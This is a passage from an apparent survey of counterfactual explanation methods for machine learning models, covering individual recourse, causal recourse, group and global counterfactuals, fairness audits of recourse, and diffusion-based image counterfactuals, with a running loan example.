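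Suppose distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. "Save 5 more" and "earn 10 more" lead to points that are 15 apart, so their similarity is 1/16 and their diversity is 0.996. If the second counterfactual were instead "earn 0.2 more and save 4.9 more", the points would be only 0.3 apart and the diversity would fall to 0.41. Moving two counterfactuals from 15 apart to 30 apart would raise their diversity only from 0.996 to 0.999. The term therefore mainly prevents near-duplicates and does little to reward moving distinct counterfactuals further apart.

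DiCE also measures the prediction error differently. If a model outputs a probability of approval and the target is 1, minimising a squared error keeps changing the input to bring the probability closer to 1, long after the model would have approved it. This makes the change larger than necessary. DiCE uses an error that falls to zero once the probability is safely above one half, at about 0.73 in Mothilal and colleagues' formula.

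DiCE handles sparsity, meaning changing as few features as possible, after the search. It restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, as long as the output stays as desired.

This search can suggest changes that a person couldn't realistically make. Mothilal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and applied DiCE to a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job. One of her four counterfactuals was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree, and another was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. Three of the four involved getting married, probably because married people in the data tend to earn more. In DiCE, users have to specify any limits on a feature's range or on which features may change.

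### What has to be present and what has to be absent

Doctors often justify a diagnosis partly by what a patient doesn't have. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use this example to introduce the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for two things:

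- a pertinent negative, which is a minimal addition to the input that would change the output, and so has to be absent for the output to stay the same
- a pertinent positive, which is a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce the same output by itself.

In the images of handwritten digits, a black pixel counts as absent. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, because adding it would make the network classify the digit as a 5. The pertinent positive was a set of pixels that the network still classified as a 3 when all the other pixels were black.

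The search for a pertinent negative minimises a weighted sum of a class error, the size of the addition and a penalty for unrealistic results. The class error falls until some other class scores higher than the original one by a chosen margin. The formula does not specify which other class, so the foil is whichever one the search can reach with the lowest weighted sum. The search for a pertinent positive has the same form, but it can select only from parts of the original input, and the original class must still score highest.

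A pertinent positive guarantees less than a "why" explanation as Ignatiev and colleagues define it, because it only has to produce the same prediction when the other features are absent.

The method also needs a sensible definition of "absent", which in the loan model could be zero. Ada's pertinent negatives would then be extra income or savings, which are ordinary counterfactuals. Her pertinent positive would be empty, because the model also refuses someone with no income and no savings. Dan would have no pertinent negative, since adding money never turns an approval into a refusal. His pertinent positive would be his whole income and savings, because he has exactly the 60 points he needs. The two searches are more informative for an image of a digit, where a missing stroke can matter as much as one that is there.

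### Resemblance to real data

A counterfactual can be valid and close to the original but describe something that could hardly exist. Plausibility is how well a counterfactual resembles real data. With images, the basic search often finds adversarial examples, which differ from the original in ways that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations of images until researchers had better ways to describe what real images are like.

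One way to ensure that a counterfactual is realistic is to use recorded cases. Nearest-neighbour methods return the most similar recorded input that received the desired output. Dan is the only approved applicant in the table, so Ada would hear that she should earn 10 more. Dan's profile is realistic, but its Euclidean distance from Ada's is more than twice that of the nearest counterfactual. Another method, FACE, links recorded cases into a network and looks for a path through it to the desired outcome.

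Other methods construct new inputs and check that they look real. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. One trained on real data usually reconstructs realistic inputs better than strange ones, so the Contrastive Explanation Method adds the reconstruction error to the quantity it minimises. According to *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), a method that uses prototypes goes further by averaging the compressed versions of nearby examples of the desired class and drawing the counterfactual towards that average.

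These methods encourage plausibility without saying how much is enough. Artelt and Hammer, whose formulation Wielopolski and colleagues adopt, set a minimum probability density, which measures how thickly examples of the desired class cluster around a point. Wielopolski and colleagues' own method, PPCEF, minimises

distance + λ × (validity shortfall + density shortfall)

The validity shortfall is zero once the model gives the desired class a probability just above one half. The density shortfall is zero once the density reaches the threshold, which is the median density of the training data. This threshold is quite demanding, since about half of the real examples fall below it. The method uses a very large λ so that a shorter distance can't make up for a shortfall.

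PPCEF estimates the density with a normalizing flow, a model that applies a series of reversible transformations to a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, until the result matches the data. To find the density at an input, PPCEF reverses the transformations to recover the starting value, calculates the density there, and corrects for how much the transformations stretched or squeezed the space. For example, if a transformation turns a starting value z into an income of 50 + 10z, it spreads the values over a range ten times as wide, so the density at each income is a tenth of the density at the corresponding z.

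The flow learns the distribution once, and gradient descent then changes Ada's input until both shortfalls disappear. An earlier method, *CeFlow* (2023), uses a flow to produce the counterfactual itself. It converts the input into its starting values, alters them, and uses the inverse function to turn them back into an input.

A density learned from data does not guarantee that a counterfactual makes sense. For instance, the counterfactual could describe someone who has worked for more years than they have lived. Separate limits on each feature can't express the rule against this, because the rule relates two features. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) aims to let experts add such rules, which earlier methods typically did not allow.

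*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes LAPACE, which produces a path of counterfactuals instead of a single one. Users can set rules about the range of a feature or which of two features must be larger. A path gives them more than one counterfactual that might satisfy all their rules.

More plausible counterfactuals are usually worse in some other respect. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods, including some for groups and whole models, and found that none was best on every measure.

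### Features that cannot change

Recourse is a change that a person could make to get a better decision. A realistic counterfactual doesn't always offer recourse. A 22-year-old woman, for example, can't become a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only among changes the person could make. They treat some features, such as age, as fixed. Others can change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose it, and some must be whole numbers, such as the number of credit cards.

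Their method is for linear models, which add up weighted features as the loan model does. It lists the allowed changes to each feature and gives each change a number for how hard it is to make. Finding the easiest combination of changes that gets an approval is an integer program, a type of problem for which efficient software exists. In their experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second to find this combination or prove that none existed.

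Suppose Ada could raise her income to at most 45 and her savings to at most 7. Her best possible score would be 45 + 14 = 59, so she would have no recourse. An ordinary gradient search could not prove this, because failing to find a counterfactual does not show that none exists. The proof holds only if the limits are correct. If Ada could earn 46, she would have recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend setting loose limits and using the cost to identify changes that are possible but drastic.

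They base their costs on percentiles. In one version, the cost of a change depends on the proportion by which it reduces the share of people ranked higher. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, from 10% to 5%, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it by only a tenth. On their logarithmic scale, the first move costs about 0.69 and the second about 0.11.

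To give people a choice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, each time ruling out the combination of features it has just used. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. The list can be misleading because it omits the features that must stay the same. Someone who makes the recommended change may still be refused if another feature changes in the meantime.

The same calculation can show whether a model leaves people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying the strength of a penalty that makes a model rely on fewer features. The penalty hardly affected the error rate, but a strong one left some people without recourse. Of those who still had it, half would have to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles or more, up from 20. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted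 on a loan. Replacing it with one recording only recent defaults could give people recourse.

They also trained one model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35. They set both to approve the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median change needed for approval was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

The rules on which features may change can permit changes that no adviser would recommend. For example, under the model trained on all ages, the flipset for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

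People also differ in what they can change, which is the subject of *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) studies whole regions of inputs without recourse, rather than single individuals.

For nonlinear models, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation near the person's input, but a failed search then doesn't prove that recourse is impossible. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) translate the model, the distance and any constraints into logical formulas and give them to a solver, which determines whether any input satisfies them all. For Ada, no valid counterfactual exists within a total change of 4, but one exists within 5. Testing limits between 4 and 5 narrows the search to the nearest counterfactual. This approach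 also works for decision trees, which gradient descent can't handle because their output stays flat and then jumps.

### When one change causes another

The methods described so far change each feature separately, as if the others would stay the same. But if Ada earns more, she will probably also save more. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) therefore look for the best action, or intervention, instead of the nearest counterfactual. Working out the effect of an action requires a causal model, which describes how a change in one feature affects the others.

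Suppose Ada's savings rise by a fixed share, c, of any rise in her income, and saving more has no effect on her income. Each extra unit of income then adds 1 + 2c to her score, so she needs her income to rise by 10/(1 + 2c).

| Share of the rise that she saves | Rise in income she needs | Resulting income | Resulting savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 48 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 45 | 7.5 |
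| 3/4 | 4 | 44 | 8 |

The statement "If your income had been 50 and your savings had stayed at 5, the model would have approved you" is true in every row. As advice, it overstates the income Ada needs in every row except the first. For example, if she saves an eighth of any rise, she needs to earn only 8 more, not 10.

The best action can also change. In the last row, Ada ends up with an income of 44 and savings of 8, a total change of 7. An income of 40 and savings of 10 is a total change of only 5, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would select that point, where she saves 5 more. But she can reach the first point by raising her income by only 4, because the extra savings follow. If earning another thousand is as hard as saving another thousand, raising her income is now the easier action. This happens whenever she saves more than half of the extra income.

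Ignoring causes can also lead to advice that understates the change needed. Suppose a better-paid job would require Ada to move house, and that moving would reduce her savings by a quarter of the increase in her income. If she earned 10 more, her savings would fall to 2.5 and her score would be 55, so the model would still refuse her. She would need to earn 20 more, which would use up all her savings.

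Wachter and colleagues defended their method's assumption that features are independent. One use of a counterfactual is to help people check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in the record of Ada's income doesn't affect her savings. They also doubted that a company could build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. This defence is reasonable for checking data, but weaker when Ada wants to know what to do next. Mothilal and colleagues offer a partial solution. They generate counterfactuals as usual, then filter out any that break a known causal rule, such as one that combines a higher degree with a lower age. The filter can remove impossible answers, but it can't calculate that Ada needs to earn only 8 more.

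The bank is unlikely to know exactly how much of a rise Ada would save. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach. Suppose the bank thinks the share she would save is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2. A rise of 8 is enough if the share is at least 1/8, so it has a 75% chance of getting Ada approved. A rise of 10 would be enough whatever the share, but would probably be more than she needs.

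### When the model is not fixed

All these methods search for a better answer from an existing model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead. During training, it generates counterfactuals by gradient descent, much as Wachter and colleagues do, and uses them to shape what the model learns. The aim is a model whose counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on which features can change and by how much. A bank could use this approach to build a new model, but not to explain a refusal from its current model.

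Some newer models have no fixed decision boundary. A model that uses in-context learning receives labelled examples along with each new case and bases its output on them, without further training. If the bank replaced some of the examples, the boundary could move, and Ada could need a different change. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) studies recourse in this setting and points out that established methods such as DiCE assume a fixed, trained model.

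## How are counterfactuals found for a group or for the whole model?

A bank that ran one of these searches for every refused applicant could get thousands of answers, too many to show how the model behaves in general. Suppose it instead wants one instruction for Ada, Ben and Cara, and judges each possible instruction by the total change it requires, in thousands.

| Instruction | Ada | Ben | Cara | Coverage | Average cost where it works |
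|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 5 more | 5 | still refused | 5 | 2 of 3 | 5 |
| Save 10 more | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Save more, each by the amount needed | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 |

The smaller fixed change is not enough for Ben, and the larger one is more than three times what Cara needs. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) avoids most of this trade-off between coverage and the size of the change by fixing only the direction, as in the last row, and letting the amount vary from person to person.

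The average cost includes only the people for whom the change works. "Save 3 more" works only for Cara, so its average cost is 3, the lowest of all. A low average may therefore mean only that a method has left out the difficult cases, so it is hard to interpret unless the coverage is also given.

A compromise is to use more than one fixed change. If the bank tells applicants with an income of at least 40 to save 5 more and the others to save 10 more, these two changes cover all three applicants, who save an average of 6.7 more.

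### Rules for subgroups

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, developed this compromise into a method called Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS). It produces rules with two levels. An outer "if" picks out a subgroup, and an inner "if" and "then" say what its members should change. For the loan model, the rules might be:

- If income is below 40: if savings are at most 5, then raise savings to 15.
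- If income is at least 40: if savings are at most 5, then raise savings to 10.

These rules would get all three applicants approved. But they set a level of savings, not an amount to add, so Cara has to save 8 more and Ada only 5, although Cara is closer to approval. The first rule would also fail for someone with an income of 20, whose score would reach only 50.

AReS begins by dividing numerical features into ranges. An algorithm called apriori then lists the combinations of conditions that are common in the data (in the experiments, those that hold for at least 1% of cases), and AReS joins them into candidate rules. Finally, it chooses a small set of candidates. Its objective rewards a set for

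- leaving few people with advice that would fail
- having a rule that applies to as many people as possible
- changing features that are easy to change
- making small changes.

The user decides how much each of these counts and limits the size of the set. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 rules, 7 conditions per rule and 10 subgroups.

The last two rewards sum costs over rules rather than people. A high-cost rule therefore counts the same whether it applies to ten people or a thousand, so a set of rules could score well even if most of the population faced high costs.

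To find out which features are easy to change, AReS can use experts' answers to questions such as "Is it harder to raise income or savings?" Experts can usually answer these more easily than they can put a number on the difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model converts the answers into costs by assuming that experts will call feature i harder than feature j with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the costs of the two features. If three experts out of four think income is harder to change, its cost is higher than that of savings by ln 3, or about 1.1. Rawal and Lakkaraju did not survey any experts for their experiments. They drew these probabilities at random, so the low costs they report for AReS show that it can minimise a given set of costs, but not that its advice would be easy to follow.

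Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so AReS uses an approximate search. With three limits on the size of the set, the search is guaranteed to find one that scores at least about 19% as high as the best possible set. Under the same limits, if everyone has some recourse, the rules will give bad advice to at most about 81% of people.

In practice, AReS did much better than that on the three datasets its developers used. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and their risk of reoffending, the advice worked for 99% of the people with an unfavourable prediction. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, it worked for 78% with a neural network but only 40% with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules.

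*Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that dividing a numerical feature into too few ranges leads to unrealistic advice, while dividing it into too many makes the search for common combinations very slow.

Counterfactual explanation trees, which Kanamori and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a decision tree instead of a set of rules. The tree sorts people into leaves, and everyone in the same leaf receives the same advice. For example, a tree for the loan model could split applicants by income, advising those below 40 to save 10 more and everyone else to save 5 more. Each person gets exactly one piece of advice because they reach only one leaf, whereas rules can overlap or fail to apply to someone.

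*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for such a tree as a stochastic local search, which tries small random changes to a candidate and mostly keeps the improvements. The search is slow, and according to Ley and colleagues, Kanamori's group reported running times of more than three hours for both their own method and AReS. Work on trees continues with *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026).

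### One direction, different amounts

Ley and colleagues' GLOBE-CE method has two stages. The first looks for a good direction by generating many random changes of the same size and keeping the one with the highest coverage. The second multiplies this change by a range of numbers and records, for each person, the smallest number that works.

Suppose that the first stage tries three changes for the refused applicants, each with a total cost of 6.

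| Change | Points added | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 6 more | 6 | Cara |
| Earn 3 more and save 3 more | 9 | Cara |
| Save 6 more | 12 | Ada and Cara |

The method keeps "save 6 more". In the second stage, it finds that Ada needs 0.83 times this change, Ben 1.67 times and Cara 0.5 times, which gives the amounts of 5, 10 and 3 in the first table.

The cost chosen for the first stage affects whether coverage can show which direction is best. At a cost of 2, none of the three changes would get anyone approved, and at a cost of 20, each would get everyone approved. In both cases, all three directions would have the same coverage.

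One direction may not be enough for a complicated model, because some people could move along it indefinitely without getting the desired output. GLOBE-CE can then add more directions, each time choosing the one that covers the most people the earlier ones missed. On HELOC, a credit-risk dataset, using three directions instead of one raised coverage from 58% to 80% for a model built from decision trees.

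How to scale a change to a category is less obvious, since nobody can move halfway from having no job to having a full-time one. Programs often store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. With three job categories, "none" would be (1, 0, 0), "part-time" (0, 1, 0) and "full-time" (0, 0, 1). GLOBE-CE adds the scaled change to these numbers and picks the category with the largest result.

Suppose the direction for this feature is (0, 0.5, 2), scaled by a number k. Someone with no job moves to (1, 0.5k, 2k), which counts as full-time once k is above 0.5. Someone with a part-time job moves to (0, 1 + 0.5k, 2k), which counts as full-time once k is above 0.67. Someone already in full-time work stays full-time. Increasing k therefore first produces the rule "if none, then full-time" and then adds the rule "if part-time, then full-time".

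Ley and colleagues prove that this happens with any direction. The "then" part is always the category with the largest number in the direction. A person in another category switches to it when k exceeds 1 divided by the difference between that number and the number for their own category. The list of rules therefore grows as k increases, as in this example for German Credit, in which numbers stand for the categories.

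| Rule added | Coverage so far | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account status 2 becomes 4 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| Account status 3 becomes 4 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| Account status 1 becomes 4 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Telephone 2 becomes 1 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| Any other employment becomes 4 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

So most refused applicants could get approved by changing only their account status. Such a list is easy to read, but it can't include rules with alternative new values, such as "if 1, then 3 or 4".

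In Ley and colleagues' results for a neural network and a single direction, the gap between GLOBE-CE and AReS was largest on Default Credit and HELOC, the two datasets with many numerical features.

| Dataset | AReS: coverage | AReS: cost | AReS: seconds | GLOBE-CE: coverage | GLOBE-CE: cost | GLOBE-CE: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% | 2.31 | 101 | 66% | 1.53 | 7 |
| German Credit | 73% | 1.6 | 2,712 | 85% | 1.2 | 2 |
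| Default Credit | 7% | 1.0 | 7,984 | 98.5% | 1.3 | 4 |
| HELOC | 5% | 1.0 | 9,999 | 93% | 4.3 | 5 |

AReS appears to require smaller changes on HELOC, but only for the 5% of people it covered, who were presumably the easiest to help. The comparison also put AReS at somewhat of a disadvantage by requiring one explanation for the whole population, whereas AReS lets users name the subgroups they care about. A faster version of AReS written by Ley and colleagues reached 52% coverage on HELOC in under two minutes, so part of the problem was the original search rather than the use of rules.

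### From many local explanations to a simple model

In 2020, Pedapati and colleagues proposed another way to get from local explanations to a global one. They train a transparent model to agree with many local contrastive explanations of the original model. People can then read the transparent model directly.

The loan model shows why local explanations can contain enough information to recover a model's rule. If Ada, Ben and Cara each change only their savings, Ada's nearest counterfactual has an income of 40 and savings of 10, Ben's has 30 and 15, and Cara's has 50 and 5. All three points are on the decision boundary. Someone who knew that the boundary was a straight line could draw it through any two of them and recover the rule that income plus twice savings must reach 60.

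A neural network's decision boundary is usually not a straight line, and a simple model can only approximate it. The simple model may agree with every explanation used to train it and still differ from the network elsewhere, so a global statement based on it is reliable only to the extent that the two models match.

### A few examples that stand for many

Some classifiers take a graph as input, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule, for example, can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The same change is hard to apply to many molecules because an atom in one may have no counterpart in another. Methods for graphs therefore tend to look for a small set of counterfactual graphs such that most inputs are close to at least one.

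In the loan model, the destinations would be approved profiles. Suppose a profile covers an applicant if the total change needed to reach it is at most 10.

| Approved profile | Covers |
|---|---|
| Income 50, savings 5 (Dan) | Ada and Cara |
| Income 40, savings 10 | Ada |
| Income 30, savings 15 | Ben |

A greedy method starts with the profile that covers the most people, which is Dan's. It then adds the profile that covers the most of the remaining people. The second profile would add nobody, so the method adds the third. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the greedy set always covers at least 63% as many people as the best set of the same size.

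*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) describes two methods that apply this idea to graphs. The earlier one, GCFExplainer, treats every possible graph as a point linked to the graphs that a single edit, such as adding an edge, would produce. It walks randomly along these links from the inputs, tending to return to graphs it has visited often, and collects those that the classifier puts in the other class. It then selects from them greedily.

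Most random edits to a molecule produce something chemically impossible, such as a fluorine atom with four bonds. Hu and Liu's method, GCFX, replaces the random walk with a generative neural network trained on real graphs. The network encodes each atom and its surroundings as a list of numbers, replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook of 1,024 learned patterns, and builds a new graph from these entries. In training, the network receives a graph and a class. If the class is the graph's original one, it learns to reproduce the graph; if it is the other class, it learns to produce a similar graph that the classifier puts in that class.

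GCFX then ranks the candidates by a combination of validity, coverage and how often they use patterns that are common in counterfactuals. It selects the top candidate, then adds others based on how much each increases coverage. Hu and Liu allowed 50 graphs for each set of molecules and 20 for an artificial dataset.

| Dataset | GCFExplainer: coverage | GCFExplainer: cost | GCFX: coverage | GCFX: cost |
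|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 33% | 0.13 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.19 |
| Activity against HIV | 27% | 0.17 | 32% | 0.21 |
| Passage into the brain | 29% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.18 |

GCFX had higher coverage on every dataset, though the improvement was small for passage into the brain. It also had a higher cost on the three sets of molecules. Even with 50 counterfactuals, about two thirds of the molecules in the last two datasets were not close to any of them, so these counterfactuals can hardly be called a description of the whole model.

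### What a common benchmark found

Developers usually test a method on datasets and models they choose themselves. CEL, the July 2026 benchmark by Furman and colleagues, runs its 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 datasets, 13 where the output is a class and 5 where it is a number. It uses two models for each type of task and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and repeats the test with each part held out in turn.

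Most of the local methods had perfect validity on the classification datasets in the main results. CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use generative models, produced some of the most plausible ones. CCHVAE took about 12 seconds on average, while the method that uses prototypes took 474. For numerical outputs, the basic search by Wachter and colleagues did better than the one alternative tested.

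Global methods varied far more. AReS had a validity of 0.17 on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, so its advice failed about five times out of six. GLOBE-CE had perfect or near-perfect validity, as did GLANCE, a method for subgroups that Furman and colleagues also ran with everyone in a single group. They attribute the difference to how the methods work. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE fix the direction of a change and vary its size, whereas AReS looks for one fixed change for everyone. That description simplifies AReS, which can give different rules to different subgroups, although each rule does specify a fixed change.

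For subgroups, the benchmark compares GLANCE with T-CREx, a method that produces rules. GLANCE matched the validity of local methods. T-CREx seldom succeeded, but when it did, it found closer and more plausible counterfactuals.

Furman and colleagues' results suggest that letting the amount of change vary matters at least as much for validity as dividing people into subgroups. GLANCE had nearly perfect validity even with one group, while T-CREx did badly with several. Furman and colleagues conclude that working with subgroups restores the validity that global methods lose. This is plausible for fixed changes, because members of a subgroup are more alike, so one change can suit more of them.

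GLANCE's counterfactuals were less realistic than those of local methods. A shared change best suits people in the middle of a group, and may give those at the edge profiles that resemble few real examples. Ben, for instance, would end up with an income of 30 and savings of 15. The model would approve him, but few people may have savings equal to half their income. A local search could have looked for a more typical profile for him.

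### Comparing the cost of recourse between groups

So far, researchers have used these methods mainly to check whether a model makes recourse harder for one group than for another. Ley and colleagues call this a recourse bias. It can exist even if the model approves the same share of each group, because the refused members of one group may be further from approval than those of the other.

Suppose Ada and Ben belong to one group and Cara to another. To be approved, Ada and Ben would need to increase their savings by at least 7.5 on average, and Cara by at least 3. Only some kinds of explanation would show an auditor this gap between the groups.

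| Explanation | Ada and Ben | Cara | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 5 more | 5, with Ben left out | 5 | none |
| Save 10 more | 10 | 10 | none |
| Save the amount needed | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The first explanation doesn't show the gap, partly because it leaves out Ben, who has the most to do. The second includes everyone but still doesn't show the gap, because the change it describes is larger than Ada and Cara need.

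The same faults can also make a model look biased when it isn't. If two groups each contained one person with Ada's income and savings, and the search returned "save 5 more" for one group and "earn 10 more" for the other, the second group would appear to face twice the cost. If each group also had someone like Ben, and the search found an answer for him in only one group, that group's average cost would be 7.5 and the other's 5. Ley and colleagues therefore argue that an audit needs the highest coverage and lowest cost achievable.

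The rules can mislead an auditor who doesn't know how many people each one applies to. To show this, Ley and colleagues built a model that was biased against women but whose recourse was harder for men. Nine in ten of the women it rejected lacked only healthcare, a change with a cost of 1, while nine in ten of the rejected men already had healthcare but needed changes with a cost of 2. Someone who read only the rules could easily get the direction of the recourse bias wrong, as participants in one of their user studies did.

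Rawal and Lakkaraju similarly warn that AReS's errors can hide a bias, especially against groups with few people in the data, or suggest one that does not exist. They recommend running it several times with different settings, showing how often each rule works, and treating any disparity as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of discrimination.

Audits also usually treat a change as equally hard for everyone. But saving 5 more may be much harder for people in one group than in another, and improving the search would not reveal this. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that how hard a change is depends on the individual, but point out that measuring this accurately could require intruding improperly on people's private lives.

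### Checking more than one setting

Some audits measure how much change a given share of each group would need to succeed, and a method called FACTS includes such a measure. In the example, half of Ada and Ben's group could get approved by saving 5 more, but the whole group would need to save 10 more. Cara's group needs 3 in either case, so the gap between the groups is 2 when half must be approved and 7 when everyone must be.

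Fragkathoulas and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by looking at a range of settings. Like the local method FACE, their method, FACEGroup, starts with a network of people in the data. It links one person to another only if the change from the first to the second is small and possible, so no one is linked to a younger person or to someone of a different race. A counterfactual for a person is someone in the data who has the desired output and can be reached from that person by following links.

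The method then chooses a small set of counterfactuals for each group. It can either cover as many people as possible within a fixed limit on how much each person must change, or cover a fixed share of the group while keeping the largest change anyone must make as small as possible. For a given number of counterfactuals, plotting coverage against the limit on change produces a curve, and the area under it summarises coverage across all the limits considered.

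Fragkathoulas and colleagues applied this to a model trained on Adult. With one counterfactual for each group, they could cover at most 63% of women and 66% of men. With nine, they could cover all the women and 99% of the men. An audit that used only one of these settings could therefore have found either group better covered, though the differences are small.

The network can also split into separate parts, which divide each group into subgroups that share possible destinations. Among both women and men, the subgroup of Black people had the highest cost for full coverage. Fragkathoulas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Black people face a greater barrier. That may be right, but these subgroups were also the largest, and the measure is the cost for the worst-off person. A maximum over more people tends to be higher even if the groups are otherwise alike, so an average would have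 been a useful check.

Their audit also excluded anyone with no feasible counterfactual, so "full coverage" means coverage of everyone who remained. If one group had more members with no recourse at all, excluding them could make that group's figures look better. Those people would need to be counted separately.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues checked counterfactuals from other methods against all of their own constraints, and few passed. On German Credit, 26% of those from GLOBE-CE passed and none of those from AReS did. Their own method, FACEGroup, scored 100%, but this was almost guaranteed because it chooses its counterfactuals from the same network that defines what is feasible. The low figures for GLOBE-CE and AReS are still a reason to set limits on which changes are possible before using either method.

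### Making the advice itself fair

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) aim to produce advice that treats groups equally, rather than to audit the model. They use two standards. Equal effectiveness means that similar shares of both groups can succeed by following the advice. Equal choice means that the same number of options work for each group, where an option counts if it works for enough of the group's members (60% in the experiments).

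Effectiveness depends on whether people can choose between options. Suppose the bank offers two, "save 5 more" and "save 10 more". If everyone picks whichever works for them, the success rate is 100% in both Cara's group and Ada and Ben's group. If the bank gives everyone "save 5 more", the rate is still 100% in Cara's group but falls to 50% in Ada and Ben's.

Ezzeddine and colleagues find a set of options with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which steps earn a reward. The program can create up to five options, changing one feature of one option at each step. When the goal is equal effectiveness, the reward rises with the average success rate and the number of useful options, and falls with the difference in success between the groups and the size of the changes.

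On a dataset about Alzheimer's disease, 87% of one group and 83% of the other succeeded when each person chose their own option. A single option for everyone worked for 76% and 79% of the two groups, respectively. Requiring an equal number of widely effective options lowered the rates to about 61% for both groups. Results were mostly better when the program first divided people into three clusters and found options for each cluster. On the Adult dataset, nearly everyone succeeded under every standard.

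In the Alzheimer's data, the features that the program could change included the score on a test of mental ability. Patients cannot simply decide to score higher, so a high success rate on this data does not mean that they have useful recourse.

Equal advice also isn't evidence that the model is fair. The program searches for options that make the groups look alike, so it could find them even if one group had to do more to be approved. Ezzeddine and colleagues recognise this risk, which they call fairwashing, and apply their method only to models they have already trained to be fair. They checked that the models' rates of favourable decisions and of errors differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups. Neither check measures how far the refused people in each group are from approval, so an audit of recourse would still need to measure this.

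## How are counterfactuals made for images?

The basic search for a counterfactual, when applied to a photograph, tends to produce an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, and the nearest image with a different output usually differs slightly in many of them.

A very simple classifier shows why. Suppose it adds up all the numbers in the image, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every number by 1 in the right direction, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, moves the total by 196,608, and nobody would notice. Changing only the numbers in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, by 4 each, moves the total by 49,152. Both changes are the same Euclidean distance from the original, about 443, but the first moves the total four times as far, so the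 search arrives at a faint change spread over the whole picture.

The result is valid, but it doesn't show which visible features matter. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways around this. The first is to explain only robust classifiers, which are trained to resist such faint changes. An image has to change visibly before a robust classifier's output does, but these classifiers are less accurate, and the approach can't explain any other kind. The second is to search only among images that are realistic according to a generative model.

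### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. In training, it receives real images mixed with random noise:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a series of steps. The network learns to estimate the noise, and subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean image. The model can produce a new, realistic image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

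Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, starts from the photograph instead. Suppose it shows a zebra and the foil is "sorrel", a chestnut horse. DVCE adds noise up to step 100 of 200, which removes detail but keeps the general layout, and then removes the noise again. At each step, it gives the current guess at the clean image to the classifier and calculates which small change would most increase the probability of "sorrel". It also calculates which change would move the image away from the original fastest. It then adjusts the denoising step in the direction

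0.1 × (towards the foil) − 0.15 × (away from the original)

DVCE first scales both directions to the same length, so the same two weights work for different images and classifiers. Like Wachter and colleagues' formula, DVCE's balances the classifier's output against the distance from the original image, while the diffusion model keeps the image realistic.

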